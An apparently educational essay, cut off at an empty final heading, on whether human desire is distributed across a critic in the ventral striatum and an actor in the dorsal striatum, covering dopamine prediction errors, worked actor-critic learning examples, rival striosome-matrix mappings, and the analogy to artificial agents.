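# Actor and critic in the striatum, and whether human desire is spread across brain systems

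## The question and the background it needs

A thirsty person sees a glass of water, reaches for it and drinks. Ordinary psychology explains this action by the person's desire for water and belief that the glass contains some. Neuroscience can describe the same action in terms of learning from reward. One influential account divides this learning between two cooperating parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. A critic in the lower (ventral) part estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation, and an actor in the upper (dorsal) part selects the action. If both descriptions are right, is the desire for water in the critic, the actor, or the two together?

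The words "actor" and "critic" come from machine learning, where engineers build programs with the same two parts. An answer about the thirsty person might therefore help us understand those programs too. Answering the question requires some anatomy, psychology of learning, and philosophy of mind.

### The striatum and its dopamine supply

The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia, a group of connected brain structures that work with the cortex to produce motivated, planned behavior. It receives fibers from most of the cortex. *Interaction Between Oxytocin and Dopamine Signaling* gives the classical division of the striatum into dorsal and ventral parts. The dorsal striatum includes most of the caudate nucleus and most of the putamen, two large structures. The ventral striatum includes the nucleus accumbens, the adjoining lower parts of the caudate and putamen, and part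 of the olfactory tubercle, a small region.

Much of the experimental work uses rodents, whose striatum is laid out somewhat differently. In primates, a band of white matter separates the caudate from the putamen. Rats and mice have one large compartment that corresponds to both, so researchers refer to regions within the rodent dorsal striatum. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* describes a dorsolateral region that receives a major input from motor areas of the cortex, and a dorsomedial region that receives input from association areas, which combine information from several sources.

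The ventral striatum makes up over 20 percent of the whole striatum in primates, according to *Neuroanatomy of Reward* (Haber, 2011). Its cortical input comes mainly from areas that deal with reward and emotion. It also receives dense projections from the amygdala, which helps register the emotional significance of things, and from the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The dorsal striatum lacks these dense projections.

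According to Haber, neither the arrangement of cells nor their chemistry marks a clear boundary for the ventral striatum, and the best way to define the region is by the inputs it receives. *Interspecies Differences in the Connectivity of Ventral Striatal Components* reports that even a magnetic resonance image with a resolution of 0.15 millimeters did not show the region distinctly. The inputs change gradually across the striatum, from reward-related cortex at its lower inner end to motor cortex at its upper outer end. "Ventral" and "dorsal" are therefore closer to the two ends of a gradient than to two organs, and a theory that puts a critic at one end and an actor at the other should also account for the middle.

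Both ends receive dopamine, a chemical messenger, from cells in the midbrain. The whole human brain has only about 400,000 neurons that produce dopamine, according to *Exploring dopamine as the master regulator of brain circuitry and mental health*. But each can reach a very large number of targets. In rodents, a single dopamine neuron that projects to the dorsal striatum may form nearly a million synapses and contact up to 5 percent of the striatum's 2.8 million neurons, according to *Nigrostriatal dopaminergic vulnerability in Parkinson's disease*. This wiring looks better suited to sending the same signal to many cells than to sending each cell a different one.

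The midbrain dopamine cells fall into two neighboring groups. Those in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) project to the ventral striatum, and those in the pars compacta, the dopamine-rich part of the substantia nigra, project mainly to the dorsal striatum. The upper part of the substantia nigra also supplies the ventral striatum, and cells in both groups respond to unexpected rewards, as Haber points out. Older work that tied the VTA pathway to reward and the nigral pathway to movement was therefore too simple. The striatum also sends fibers back to the midbrain, and those from its ventral part reach a wide stretch of the dopamine cells. The ventral striatum can therefore influence more than its own dopamine supply.

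Learning theorists became interested in dopamine neurons because of when they fire. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) summarizes a pattern in recordings from monkeys that Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague drew attention to in the 1990s. Most of the recorded neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, less when an expected reward failed to come, and at their usual rate when a fully expected reward came. This pattern resembles a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted just before. Some learning algorithms use this quantity as a teaching signal. Not every dopamine neuron behaves this way, and researchers now study the differences between them.

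### Two kinds of conditioning

An animal can learn two different things about a reward. In Pavlovian conditioning, it learns that a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does, and the cue comes to trigger responses such as salivation or approach. In instrumental conditioning, it learns which action brings the outcome. The thirsty person has presumably learned in both ways, since the sight of a full glass predicts water and reaching for the glass gets it.

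To an observer, a Pavlovian response can look just like a deliberate attempt to get something. The psychologists Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit up a small disk, or key, in front of pigeons and then delivered grain. The birds did not have to do anything to receive it, but 68 of 70 pecked the key within 160 trials, most for the first time between trials 20 and 40. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, which recounts the experiment, adds that birds in control groups, for which the light did not come before food, did not reliably start pecking. The result was striking because researchers had treated key pecking as a model case of instrumental behavior.

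A harsher arrangement separates the two kinds of learning. The light still predicts food, but pecking the key now cancels the delivery. A bird that learned only from the consequences of its actions should stop pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that in an experiment by David and Harriet Williams, the pigeons never stopped completely, and only one collected more than 90 percent of the available food. In *Reframing dopamine*, Lloyd and Dayan (2023) explain such failures as a conflict between the cue, which triggers approach because it predicts something good, and the instrumental rule, under which the animal must hold still to get the reward. They model the conflict by adding a quantity proportional to the predicted value of the situation to the learned value of acting, so a higher predicted value strengthens the tendency to act even when acting forfeits the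 reward.

Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect, the classic account of instrumental learning, in 1911. In his wording, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*, responses closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", so that they are more likely when the situation recurs. Responses followed by discomfort lose some of their connection. The law therefore describes changes in the link between a situation and a response, which is close to what an actor stores. A Pavlovian prediction, which takes no account of what the animal does, is close to what a critic stores. Experimenters can use this resemblance, because a purely Pavlovian task should engage a critic while leaving an actor little to learn.

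### Theories of desire and the meaning of "realize"

Someone who wants tea will tend to make some, enjoy the thought of it, and find that thought returning. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, makes their state of mind a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys the main answers, and three families of them matter most here.

According to action-based theories, which are the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. According to pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have the thing and displeasure when one seems to lack it. According to the reward theory, which the philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed, it is to treat the thing as a reward, in the sense that representing it drives a particular kind of unconscious learning.

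Some philosophers decline to choose among these theories and hold that a desire is whatever has enough of the familiar features. One version of this view ascribes desires to the whole organism based on its behavior, so on that version it is a mistake to look for a part of the brain that holds the desire. The other theories allow such a search. Philosophers have also begun to search in the opposite direction, starting from the learning model. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, in a person corresponds to the reward function, the component of such a model that assigns an immediate payoff.

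Desires can also be occurrent or standing. The thirsty person's desire is occurrent, meaning that it is at work right now. Many desires are standing ones, as when a person wants new skates for months but thinks about them only now and then. An occurrent desire would presumably show up in the brain as activity. A standing desire might consist only of synaptic strengths, shaped by past learning, that have their effect when the occasion comes. A claim about where desire is located could concern either kind, and evidence about where one is located does not automatically settle where the other is.

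Philosophers say that a physical state "realizes" a mental state when it plays that mental state's role in a given creature or machine. The idea belongs to functionalism, the doctrine that what makes something a pain or a desire is what it does in its system, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as its example. Suppose pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause distress and wincing. If the firing of certain nerve fibers plays this role in humans, that firing realizes human pain. A silicon state that played the same role in an android would realize pain in the android.

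Functionalists disagree about whether to identify pain with its functional role or with whatever fills that role in a given creature. On the second view, finding what realizes a desire is finding the desire itself, while on the first it is finding the machinery that gives the creature its desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* acknowledges that metaphysicians still dispute how to characterize realization in general. The loose notion of filling a role is enough to state the question here.

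Realization is distributed when several components together realize one mental state and none of them realizes it alone. Similarly, the spring, bar and catch of a mousetrap work together to trap mice, and none of them is a mousetrap by itself. Distributed realization differs from multiple realization, in which different kinds of physical state realize the same mental state, perhaps in different creatures. It also differs from a brain having two desires for water, one in each of two systems. The interesting claim is that a desire extends across components with different jobs, which is stronger than the claim that a desire involves many neurons, which hardly anyone would deny.

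### The argument

The argument at issue starts from a claim about the brain and ends with one about machines:

1. In the human brain, the critic is in the ventral striatum and the actor is in the dorsal striatum.
2. The critic and the actor together realize a human desire, and neither realizes it alone.
3. Some artificial agents have the same organization, with one component that predicts reward and another that selects actions.
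4. Therefore the desires of those agents, like human desires, are spread across separate components.

Premise 1 is empirical, so recordings, brain scans and the effects of brain damage can all count for or against it. It claims both that the brain has a separable critic and actor and that they are in these two locations. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. A rival proposal places the critic and actor in striosomes and matrix, two tissue compartments that interleave throughout the striatum. If that proposal were correct, premise 1 would be false, but a human desire might still be distributed, though across different tissue. The argument would face a much more serious problem if the brain had no separable critic and actor.

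Premise 2 is philosophical, and brain scans alone could not establish it. Someone could accept the whole mapping and still hold that the desire belongs to the actor and the critic only trains it, or that the desire belongs to the critic and the actor only carries it out. Something can help produce a behavior without being part of the desire behind it. The thirsty person's eyes help guide the hand to the glass, but nobody counts them as part of wanting water. The premise therefore needs a principle that distinguishes the parts of a desire from its causes and effects.

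Premise 3 is an analogy. Many programs do contain an actor and a critic, but they may not share the features that make the human state a desire. The conclusion also assumes that these programs desire things, which is not part of the premise. Tan's argument in *Can machines have desires?* could fill this gap. Tan uses the reward theory to argue that actor-critic programs can treat things as rewards and so can plausibly have desires. The step to machines would then depend on one contested theory of desire.

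Each premise can be false even if the others are true. The argument could still extend to machines without premise 1, because engineers know which components they built and don't need anatomy to find them. It would then have to rest on a theory of desire alone, without the human brain as a precedent.

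## How an actor-critic learner works

The actor-critic design grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of correct answers. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) had a program try to balance a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart back and forth. The program's only guidance was a failure signal when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track. By then the program had made many pushes, and the signal did not indicate which of them had caused the failure.

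The program dealt with this problem using two simple units loosely modeled on neurons. One unit, the actor, selected the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure, so it could evaluate the situation after each push instead of only at the end. By 1995 modelers were proposing locations for the two parts in the basal ganglia, as Joel, Niv and Ruppin (2002) recount in *Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia*. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treat actor-critic methods as one of the field's main families.

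In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) placed both the actor and the critic inside the animal, and warned against equating the actor with the whole animal and the critic with an outside judge. An animal probably contains many such pairs, and an actor's "actions" may be signals to other parts of the brain rather than movements. Barto also distinguished a fixed and an adaptive part of what "critic" can mean. The fixed part registers how rewarding an event is in itself, such as a mouthful of water to someone thirsty, and the adaptive part learns to predict such rewards. From here on, "critic" means only the adaptive part.

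### One learning cycle

An actor-critic learner stores two sets of numbers, which Lloyd and Dayan (2015), in *Tamping Ramping*, describe as sitting in different memory structures. The critic stores a state value, V(s), for each situation s. It is an estimate of the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The actor stores a preference, H(s, a), for each action a in each situation. The preferences determine the policy, which is the probability of each action. One cycle of learning has six steps:

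1. The learner registers the present situation, s.
2. The actor converts its preferences into probabilities and draws an action. A common conversion is the softmax, which for two actions A and B gives A the probability e^H(A) / (e^H(A) + e^H(B)).
3. The action has an outcome, consisting of a reward r (which may be zero) and a new situation, s′.
4. The learner computes the reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
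5. The critic changes its estimate for the situation just left by a fraction α of the error: V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ.
6. The actor changes its preference for the action just taken by a fraction β of the same error: H(s, a) becomes H(s, a) + βδ. Preferences for the other actions stay the same.

The last two steps follow Barto's rules. In his version, the learner always takes the action with the most active unit. The softmax instead gives every action some chance, so the learner keeps trying alternatives. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between preferences, so two actions with preferences of 0 and 1 have the same probabilities as two with preferences of 100 and 101.

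The error formula follows from the definition of value. If the critic's estimates are correct, the value of a situation equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The error measures how far two successive estimates depart from this rule. The critic uses the second estimate to correct the first, because the second is combined with an actual reward and so tends to be a little more accurate. Barto compares the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", and notes that it converges on the correct predictions under fairly general conditions.

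A single error therefore makes the critic's next prediction more accurate, whatever action the learner took, and makes the actor more or less likely to choose that action again.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between options A and B. Option A gives 1 unit of reward 60% of the time, option B gives 1 unit 30% of the time, and otherwise they give nothing. Each trial ends with the outcome, so no later situation has any value and the error is r − V. V and both preferences start at zero, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The table shows one possible run of eight trials, in which A gives a reward three times out of five and B once out of three.

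| Trial | Choice | Reward | Error | V afterward | Preference for A | Preference for B | Chance of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1 | +1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 2 | A | 1 | +0.80 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 3 | B | 0 | −0.36 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 52% |
| 4 | A | 0 | −0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 48% |
| 5 | A | 1 | +0.77 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 6 | B | 0 | −0.38 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 63% |
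| 7 | A | 1 | +0.69 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 70% |
| 8 | A | 0 | −0.45 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 65% |

The learner gets a lucky win on B at the start, so it briefly favors B, the worse option. On trial 2, A is rewarded for the first time, but the error is only 0.80 because the win on B has already raised V, the critic's prediction, to 0.20. The critic has one prediction for the whole situation and updates it after either option is chosen.

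Eight trials are too few to establish much, but we can calculate the long-run tendency. Suppose the learner chooses A on a fraction p of trials and V has settled at the average reward, which is 0.3 + 0.3p. As long as the learner sometimes chooses each option, the average error is positive after A, at 0.3(1 − p), and negative after B, at −0.3p. If it chooses each option half the time, V is 0.45 and the average errors are +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B. B is rewarded fairly often, but less than the learner's average, so the preference for B falls. As the learner chooses A more often, V rises toward 0.6 and learning slows down.

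In this example the critic only supplies a standard of comparison. When reward comes after a sequence of actions, the critic's values also allow the earlier actions to be learned. A thirsty person must first reach for the glass and then drink, and only drinking is rewarding in itself. With the same learning rates and γ = 0.9, reaching produces no error on the first occasion, because every value is still zero. Drinking produces an error of 1, which raises the value of having the glass in hand to 0.20. On the second occasion, reaching therefore produces an error of 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the preference for reaching rises by 0.09 even though no reward immediately follows it. With repetition, value spreads back in the same way to earlier and earlier situations.

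### Two ways to remove the critic

If all learning stopped after trial 8 in the two-option example and V were deleted, the chance of choosing A would still be 65%. The softmax formula contains only the two preferences, so the critic's estimate is not used in making the choice. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) note in a footnote to *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* that only the policy determines decisions, although an actor-critic needs state values to learn a good policy.

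This result holds only if learning stops. If the actor keeps updating its preferences without a critic, it learns as it does in the second experiment, which deletes the critic from the start. V is then always zero, so the error equals the reward. Every win adds 0.5 to the preference for the chosen option, and a loss leaves it unchanged.

Without a critic, the same eight choices and outcomes would raise the preference for A to 1.50 and the preference for B to 0.50. B keeps all the strength it gained from its one win, whereas with a critic it ended at 0.13. The learner still favors A, the better option, and has a 73% chance of choosing it. This is higher than with the critic because A happened to win three times and its losses didn't lower the preference for it.

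Without a critic, the learner can get stuck on the worse option, B, if early luck favors it. With p as the chance of choosing A, the preference for A grows by an average of 0.5 × 0.6p per trial and the preference for B by 0.5 × 0.3(1 − p), so B's grows faster whenever p is below one third. Two wins on B in the first two trials lower p to 27%. From there, B's preference tends to pull further ahead, because the learner chooses B often and failures never lower its preference for B.

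With a critic, the same two wins lower the chance of choosing A to 29%, which is hardly better than without one. But they also raise V to 0.36, which is more than B's average reward. The next choice of B therefore produces an average error of −0.06, while a choice of A produces +0.24, so the learner tends to recover.

Deleting the critic does even more harm when reward is delayed. In the example of the glass, the error after reaching would always be zero, since no reward comes then. The learner would strengthen drinking but never reaching. Barto explains that, in general, a learner that responds only to immediate reward cannot learn to bring about later reward, and may even reduce its chances of getting it.

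Both versions of the second experiment assume that reward reaches the error calculation by a separate route, as it does in Barto's network. If removing the critic also eliminated the error signal, the preferences would stop changing. An experimenter who damages a supposed critic in an animal would therefore need to know which of these effects the damage has.

### Three other designs

A learner can do without a separate actor. One design of this kind is Q-learning, the method that Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) focused on when they presented reinforcement learning as a simple, direct approach to control problems. It stores an action value, Q(s, a), for each action in each situation. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, states the general difference: a state value is the return expected from a situation under a given policy, and an action value is the return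 expected after first taking a particular action there. After each outcome, Q-learning changes the value of the chosen action by a fraction of this error:

δ = r + γ × (the highest action value in s′) − Q(s, a)

In the example, the two action values would settle near 0.6 and 0.3. The learner could then take the action with the higher value or pass both values through a softmax. Its policy is computed from the values and not stored separately, so deleting them after learning would leave the learner with no basis for choosing.

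Critic-free policy learning, which keeps the actor and drops the critic, can work. The second deletion experiment shows only that the simple rule in step 6 needs a critic. The algorithm REINFORCE uses a different rule, which takes account of how likely the action was. With two options and a single reward per trial, it raises the chosen option's preference by β times the reward times the probability of the *other* option, and lowers the other preference by the same amount. A rarely chosen option thus gets a bigger boost from each reward, which compensates for having fewer chances to be rewarded. On average, the preferences then move in A's favor at every value of p, without any prediction of reward.

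For sequences of actions, REINFORCE updates only after the sequence ends, using the total reward that followed each action. Reaching for the glass would therefore get credit for the drink. Learning is slow and erratic because the total also depends on everything else that happened along the way. Subtracting a predicted state value from the total makes the updates steadier. Some researchers don't call this prediction a critic, because they reserve the word for predictions that stand in for rewards still to come.

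A planner stores a model of the world and uses it to work out what to do when it has to act. According to Daw and colleagues, the model needs to include which situations each action leads to, what outcomes occur there, and how much each outcome is currently worth. The planner searches through possible sequences of actions and adds up the expected worth of each. A full search is rarely practical, so many planners look only a few steps ahead and use stored values for the rest. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s, worked roughly like this. After each roll of the dice, it estimated the value of the position that each of the 20 or so possible moves would produce, and made the move with the best result. It had learned state values, as a critic does, but it needed them to choose every move.

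The result of the first deletion experiment therefore depends on the kind of critic. Deleting the state values leaves the learner's choices intact if those values only train a stored policy, but disrupts its choices if it uses the values to decide.

### Observations that would tell the designs apart

Several learning designs use prediction errors, so finding these errors in a brain does not show that it contains an actor and a critic. One more specific test is to check which prediction is subtracted from the reward to give the error. Suppose an experimenter makes the learner take A and B equally often until its predictions are accurate. The state value is then 0.45, and the action values are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. An actor-critic subtracts the state value, so a win produces an error of +0.55 with either option. A Q-learner subtracts the value of the chosen action, so a win produces an error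 of +0.40 with A and +0.70 with B, where wins are less common.

The result of this test depends on how the learner divides up the task. Once the learner has committed to A, waiting for the outcome may count as a new state with its own value of 0.6. An actor-critic would then also produce an error of +0.40 when A is rewarded, plus an error of about +0.15 at the moment of commitment, when the state value rises from 0.45 to 0.6 (ignoring discounting). An experimenter therefore has to make an assumption about this division and measure errors at the right moments.

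Another test is whether the learner stores a policy separately from its values. Action values settle at the average reward each option gives, but preferences have no fixed point to settle at. In the worked example, the gap between them keeps widening, ever more slowly, as long as the learner tries both options. Intervening would give stronger evidence than recording. If disrupting the stored values during training impairs learning, but disrupting them after training leaves choices intact, something other than those values must be guiding the choices.

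Preferences can be hard to distinguish from values in practice. Daw and colleagues use a version of the actor-critic in which the actor stores "advantages", meaning how much better or worse each action is than the state's overall value. In the example with equal choices, the advantages would be +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B, and adding the state value of 0.45 to each gives the two action values. Brain activity that reflects how good an option is could therefore come from an actor of this kind, so it is not by itself evidence for Q-learning.

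Planners are easier to identify, because they respond at once when an outcome loses value. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and then eats until it is full. A planner whose model registers the change will stop pressing without trying the lever again. An actor-critic or a Q-learner will keep pressing until new experience changes its stored preferences or values. The test can therefore distinguish planning from stored habits, but it cannot show that a habit comes from an actor and a critic. Daw and colleagues report that animals show both patterns, depending on factors such as the amount of training, and conclude that an actor-critic can be only part of how animals select actions.

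## How the two parts were mapped onto the striatum

An actor-critic learner uses a single error to correct both of its parts. In the 1990s, dopamine began to look like the brain's version of that error. The firing of dopamine cells closely followed the formula for the error, their fibers reached the whole striatum, and the dopamine they released changed the strength of synapses there. These findings didn't show where in the striatum the actor and critic were, and modelers have proposed two incompatible answers.

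### Dopamine as a prediction error

The bursts for unexpected rewards and dips for missing ones change with training. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a monkey that learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, to get fruit juice. Over several days, the burst shifted from the juice to the light. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the dip came when the juice was due, more than a second after the cue.

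The formula δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) accounts for all of this. An untrained critic predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error equal to r. After training, the light comes without warning and raises the prediction, which produces a positive error. The juice then produces no error because the critic predicted it. If no juice comes, the error is −V(s). In the glass of water example, the error spread back from drinking to reaching in the same way.

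*A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) reviews recordings by Romo and Schultz which suggest that the bursts have more to do with reward than with movement, even though losing dopamine cells causes severe movement problems. Monkeys reached into a covered box whenever they chose. Over 80% of the recorded neurons fired when the hand touched food, but not when the arm moved or the hand touched a bare wire. When the box's door opened to trigger the reach instead, 77% fired when the door opened and not when the hand touched the food.

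Recordings cannot show that dopamine causes learning, but experiments on blocking give better evidence. In blocking, an animal that already knows one cue predicts food learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the first cue predicts the food fully and leaves no error to learn from. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

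However, according to Dudhabhate and Costa, error-like firing is clearest in the cells that run from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. Some dopamine cells also respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, although the error in value should then be about zero. An actor in the dorsal striatum would need the error signal as much as a critic in the ventral striatum, but the evidence for that signal is weaker in the dorsal striatum.

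The error must also be able to change what each part has stored. Nearly 20,000 cortical inputs converge on a single striatal neuron, according to *Models of basal ganglia*, and dopamine fibers end on the same branches of the cell. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008), in *Silencing the critics*, describe a "three factor" rule for the cortical synapses. When a cortical input and the striatal neuron are active together, the synapse between them gets stronger if dopamine arrives and weaker if it doesn't.

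This is close to what an actor needs. The cortical input represents the situation, the neuron's own firing represents the action, and dopamine supplies the error. Because the error comes after the action, the synapse must stay receptive briefly. Barto pointed out that a critic's synapses can use a simpler rule, since they only need to track which inputs were active.

One experiment that Takahashi and colleagues cite shows the factors working together. Researchers gave rats low doses of two drugs in the core of the nucleus accumbens. One drug blocked a type of dopamine receptor, and the other blocked a receptor for the transmitter that cortical fibers release. Neither dose alone impaired the rats' learning to press a lever for food, but the combination did. The result does not show that an actor uses this rule, because the accumbens is in the ventral striatum and interfering with a critic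 would also slow the learning of actions.

### The first proposal: striosomes and matrix

Barto suggested in 1995 that dopamine both corrects the critic's predictions and reinforces the actor's choices. In a companion chapter, Houk, Adams and Barto proposed that the critic is in the striosomes, which form irregular islands, and the actor is in the surrounding matrix.

The two compartments develop at different times and differ in chemistry. The matrix makes up about 85% of the striatum, according to *Morphological elucidation of basal ganglia circuits contributing reward prediction* (Fujiyama, Takahashi and Karube, 2015). The compartments look the same without special staining, which has made the proposal hard to test.

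Joel and colleagues set out how the circuit would compute the error. Each term in the formula corresponds to one input to the dopamine cells:

- The reward, r, is excitation from the lateral hypothalamus when something like food or water arrives.
- The new prediction, V(s′), is fast excitation that starts in the striosomes and travels through the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia.
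- The old prediction, −V(s), is slow, direct inhibition from the striosomes.

In someone who has learned what a full glass means, seeing one would activate striosome neurons. The fast route would make the dopamine cells fire. The slow inhibition would still be active when the water reached the mouth, and would cancel the excitation from the hypothalamus. But slow inhibition cannot produce a sharp dip at the exact moment when an expected reward fails to come. Later models addressed this by giving each cue a series of internal signals, one for each moment after it appears, so that the network could learn which moment mattered. Houk, Adams and Barto said much less about the actor. In their sketch, the matrix works with the thalamus and frontal cortex to produce commands or plans.

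The dopamine recordings did not favor the striatum, or any other location, for the critic. The model by Montague and colleagues explains the recorded bursts and dips with predictions stored in the connections leading from the cortex to the dopamine cells. Those connections could change anywhere along the route, possibly including the amygdala. So many inputs converge on so few dopamine cells that the output can only be a single number, which the cells broadcast widely.

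### Anatomical objections

Joel and colleagues argued in a 2002 review that the known wiring did not support the striosome proposal. In rats, the striosomes of the dorsal striatum have two-way connections with only a fairly small group of dopamine cells, so they could explain the behavior of only that group. In primates, nobody had shown that the striatal neurons with two-way connections to dopamine cells were in striosomes. The route through the subthalamic nucleus was also a problem because it appeared to start in the matrix.

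Another objection concerned timing. The direct route from the striatum to the dopamine cells is inhibitory, while the excitatory route crosses at least two inhibitory synapses, so the inhibition would probably arrive first. The dopamine cells would then receive the old prediction minus the new one, the reverse of what the model requires. A cue that predicted reward would silence them instead of making them fire.

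This last objection applies to any single group of striatal neurons, including those in the ventral striatum. Joel and colleagues suggested that the prefrontal cortex might supply both signals, exciting the dopamine cells directly and inhibiting them after a delay through the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum would then carry one term of the error, and the predictions would come from the cortex.

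They did conclude that the ventral striatum was possibly part of the mechanism behind dopamine firing, because it projects to most of the dopamine system and many of its neurons respond to rewards and to cues that predict them. Six years later, Takahashi and colleagues, including one of the same researchers, cited this review for the stronger view that the critic's values are in the ventral striatum and the actor is in the dorsal striatum. *Safety out of control* still describes the actor's placement as tentative.

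### The two mappings compared

Both mappings store what the learner knows in synapses from the cortex. Takahashi and colleagues place state values in the synapses onto ventral striatal neurons, while *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* places them in the synapses onto striosome neurons. The mappings use different connections for the rest of the cycle.

| | Ventral and dorsal | Striosomes and matrix |
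|---|---|---|
| Critic | Ventral striatum, chiefly the nucleus accumbens | Striosomes, in every region of the striatum |
| Actor | Dorsal striatum, or only its dorsolateral part | Matrix, in every region of the striatum |
| Main inputs to the critic | Reward-related cortex, amygdala, hippocampus | Orbitofrontal cortex, insula and other areas concerned with emotion |
| Main inputs to the actor | Motor and sensory cortex | Motor, sensory and parietal cortex, with about three times as much thalamic input as striosomes |
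| Critic's route to the dopamine cells | Fibers to both dopamine groups, including cells that supply the dorsal striatum | Direct fibers from striosomes, which the matrix lacks |
| Return of the error | Largely different dopamine cells for critic and actor | The same dopamine cells for both |

The dopamine projections that carry the error back to the striatum fit the striosome-matrix mapping better than the ventral-dorsal one. Fujiyama and colleagues traced the fibers of individual dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra and found that every neuron they traced reached both striosomes and matrix, although some projected more to one than the other. A critic and an actor in those compartments would therefore get the same error automatically. In the ventral-dorsal mapping, two largely separate groups of dopamine neurons would have to carry matching errors.

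Both mappings work only if the critic can influence dopamine cells, which is uncertain. Fujiyama and colleagues cite an experiment in which striatal neurons made only very weak connections with dopamine cells and much stronger ones with neighboring inhibitory neurons. More recent work has found stronger effects from striosomes. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) cites experiments on living animals in which activating striosome fibers to the substantia nigra suppressed dopamine release. It also describes two indirect routes by which striosomes can increase dopamine activity, neither of which is the disputed route through the subthalamic nucleus.

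These findings answer some of the 2002 objections, but not the one about timing. Striosomes directly and strongly inhibit dopamine cells, and a rebound of excitation follows, but a critic would need the excitation to come before the inhibition.

The ventral-dorsal mapping has changed too. Takahashi and colleagues restrict the standard actor to the dorsolateral striatum, which supports habits. They think the dorsomedial striatum may contain a second actor that chooses actions based on their specific outcomes. Pavlovian responses might come from a third actor, or directly from value predictions. They also consider splitting the critic in two, with one part predicting overall value and the other predicting specific outcomes. The ventral critic and dorsal actor would then be only one pair among several actors and critics working in parallel.

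### Critics for goals, strategies and actions

Koszeghy and Passecker prefer the striosome-matrix mapping for the whole striatum, partly because the evidence for a ventral critic may be confounded. Striosomes take up a larger share of the ventral striatum than of the dorsal striatum. If a measurement mixes the two compartments, an apparent difference in function between the ventral and dorsal striatum could be due to their different proportions of striosomes and matrix.

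Suppose, using invented numbers, that only striosome neurons signal value, and that they make up 30% of the ventral striatum but 15% of the dorsal striatum. A brain scan that averages over all the neurons in a region would measure a value signal twice as strong in the ventral part. If the dorsal signal were too weak to reach statistical significance, the scan would seem to show a critic only in the ventral striatum, even though both regions had one.

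The confound is only a possibility until someone measures the two compartments separately. Koszeghy and Passecker report that striosome neurons respond more to reward-predicting cues than matrix neurons do, and carry more information about expected outcomes. They know of no direct experimental evidence that isolates the matrix's role in carrying out actions. They argue that most recordings from the dorsal striatum probably reflect matrix neurons, because the matrix fills 80–85% of it, but that doesn't show that matrix neurons do something striosome neurons do not.

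Their other reason comes from a larger theory of how the striatum is organized. They propose that the ventral striatum keeps an animal committed to a goal, the dorsomedial striatum to a strategy for reaching it, and the dorsolateral striatum to the actions that carry out the strategy. Each region works in a loop with its own part of the frontal cortex. Within each region, the matrix holds the current choice and the striosomes evaluate it.

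For example, a rat might search for food in bowls that differ in their odor and in the material that fills them. Its goal is the food, its strategy might be to follow a certain odor, and its action might be to go left. If the rat finds nothing, food isn't necessarily worth less to it, since even a good strategy sometimes fails. Koszeghy and Passecker argue that separate critics would be useful because they would allow the rat to lower its estimate of the strategy without lowering its estimate of the goal. The evidence in the experiments they cite for this example comes mainly from damage to the prefrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, and they infer the roles of the other two regions from different work.

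They also cite reports from two patients receiving electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum. Within a minute of the current being switched on, one patient remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral and planned to go, which he did the next day. The other said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier. Koszeghy and Passecker see these remarks as signs that the ventral striatum can engage specific goals. But two remarks are weak evidence, and a general rise in motivation could have prompted both.

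If the framework is right, the ventral striatum is more than a critic, because its matrix helps to select goals. The thirsty person's commitment to getting water and the movement of the hand would then each involve their own actor and critic, in different regions.

### The spiral from ventral to dorsal striatum

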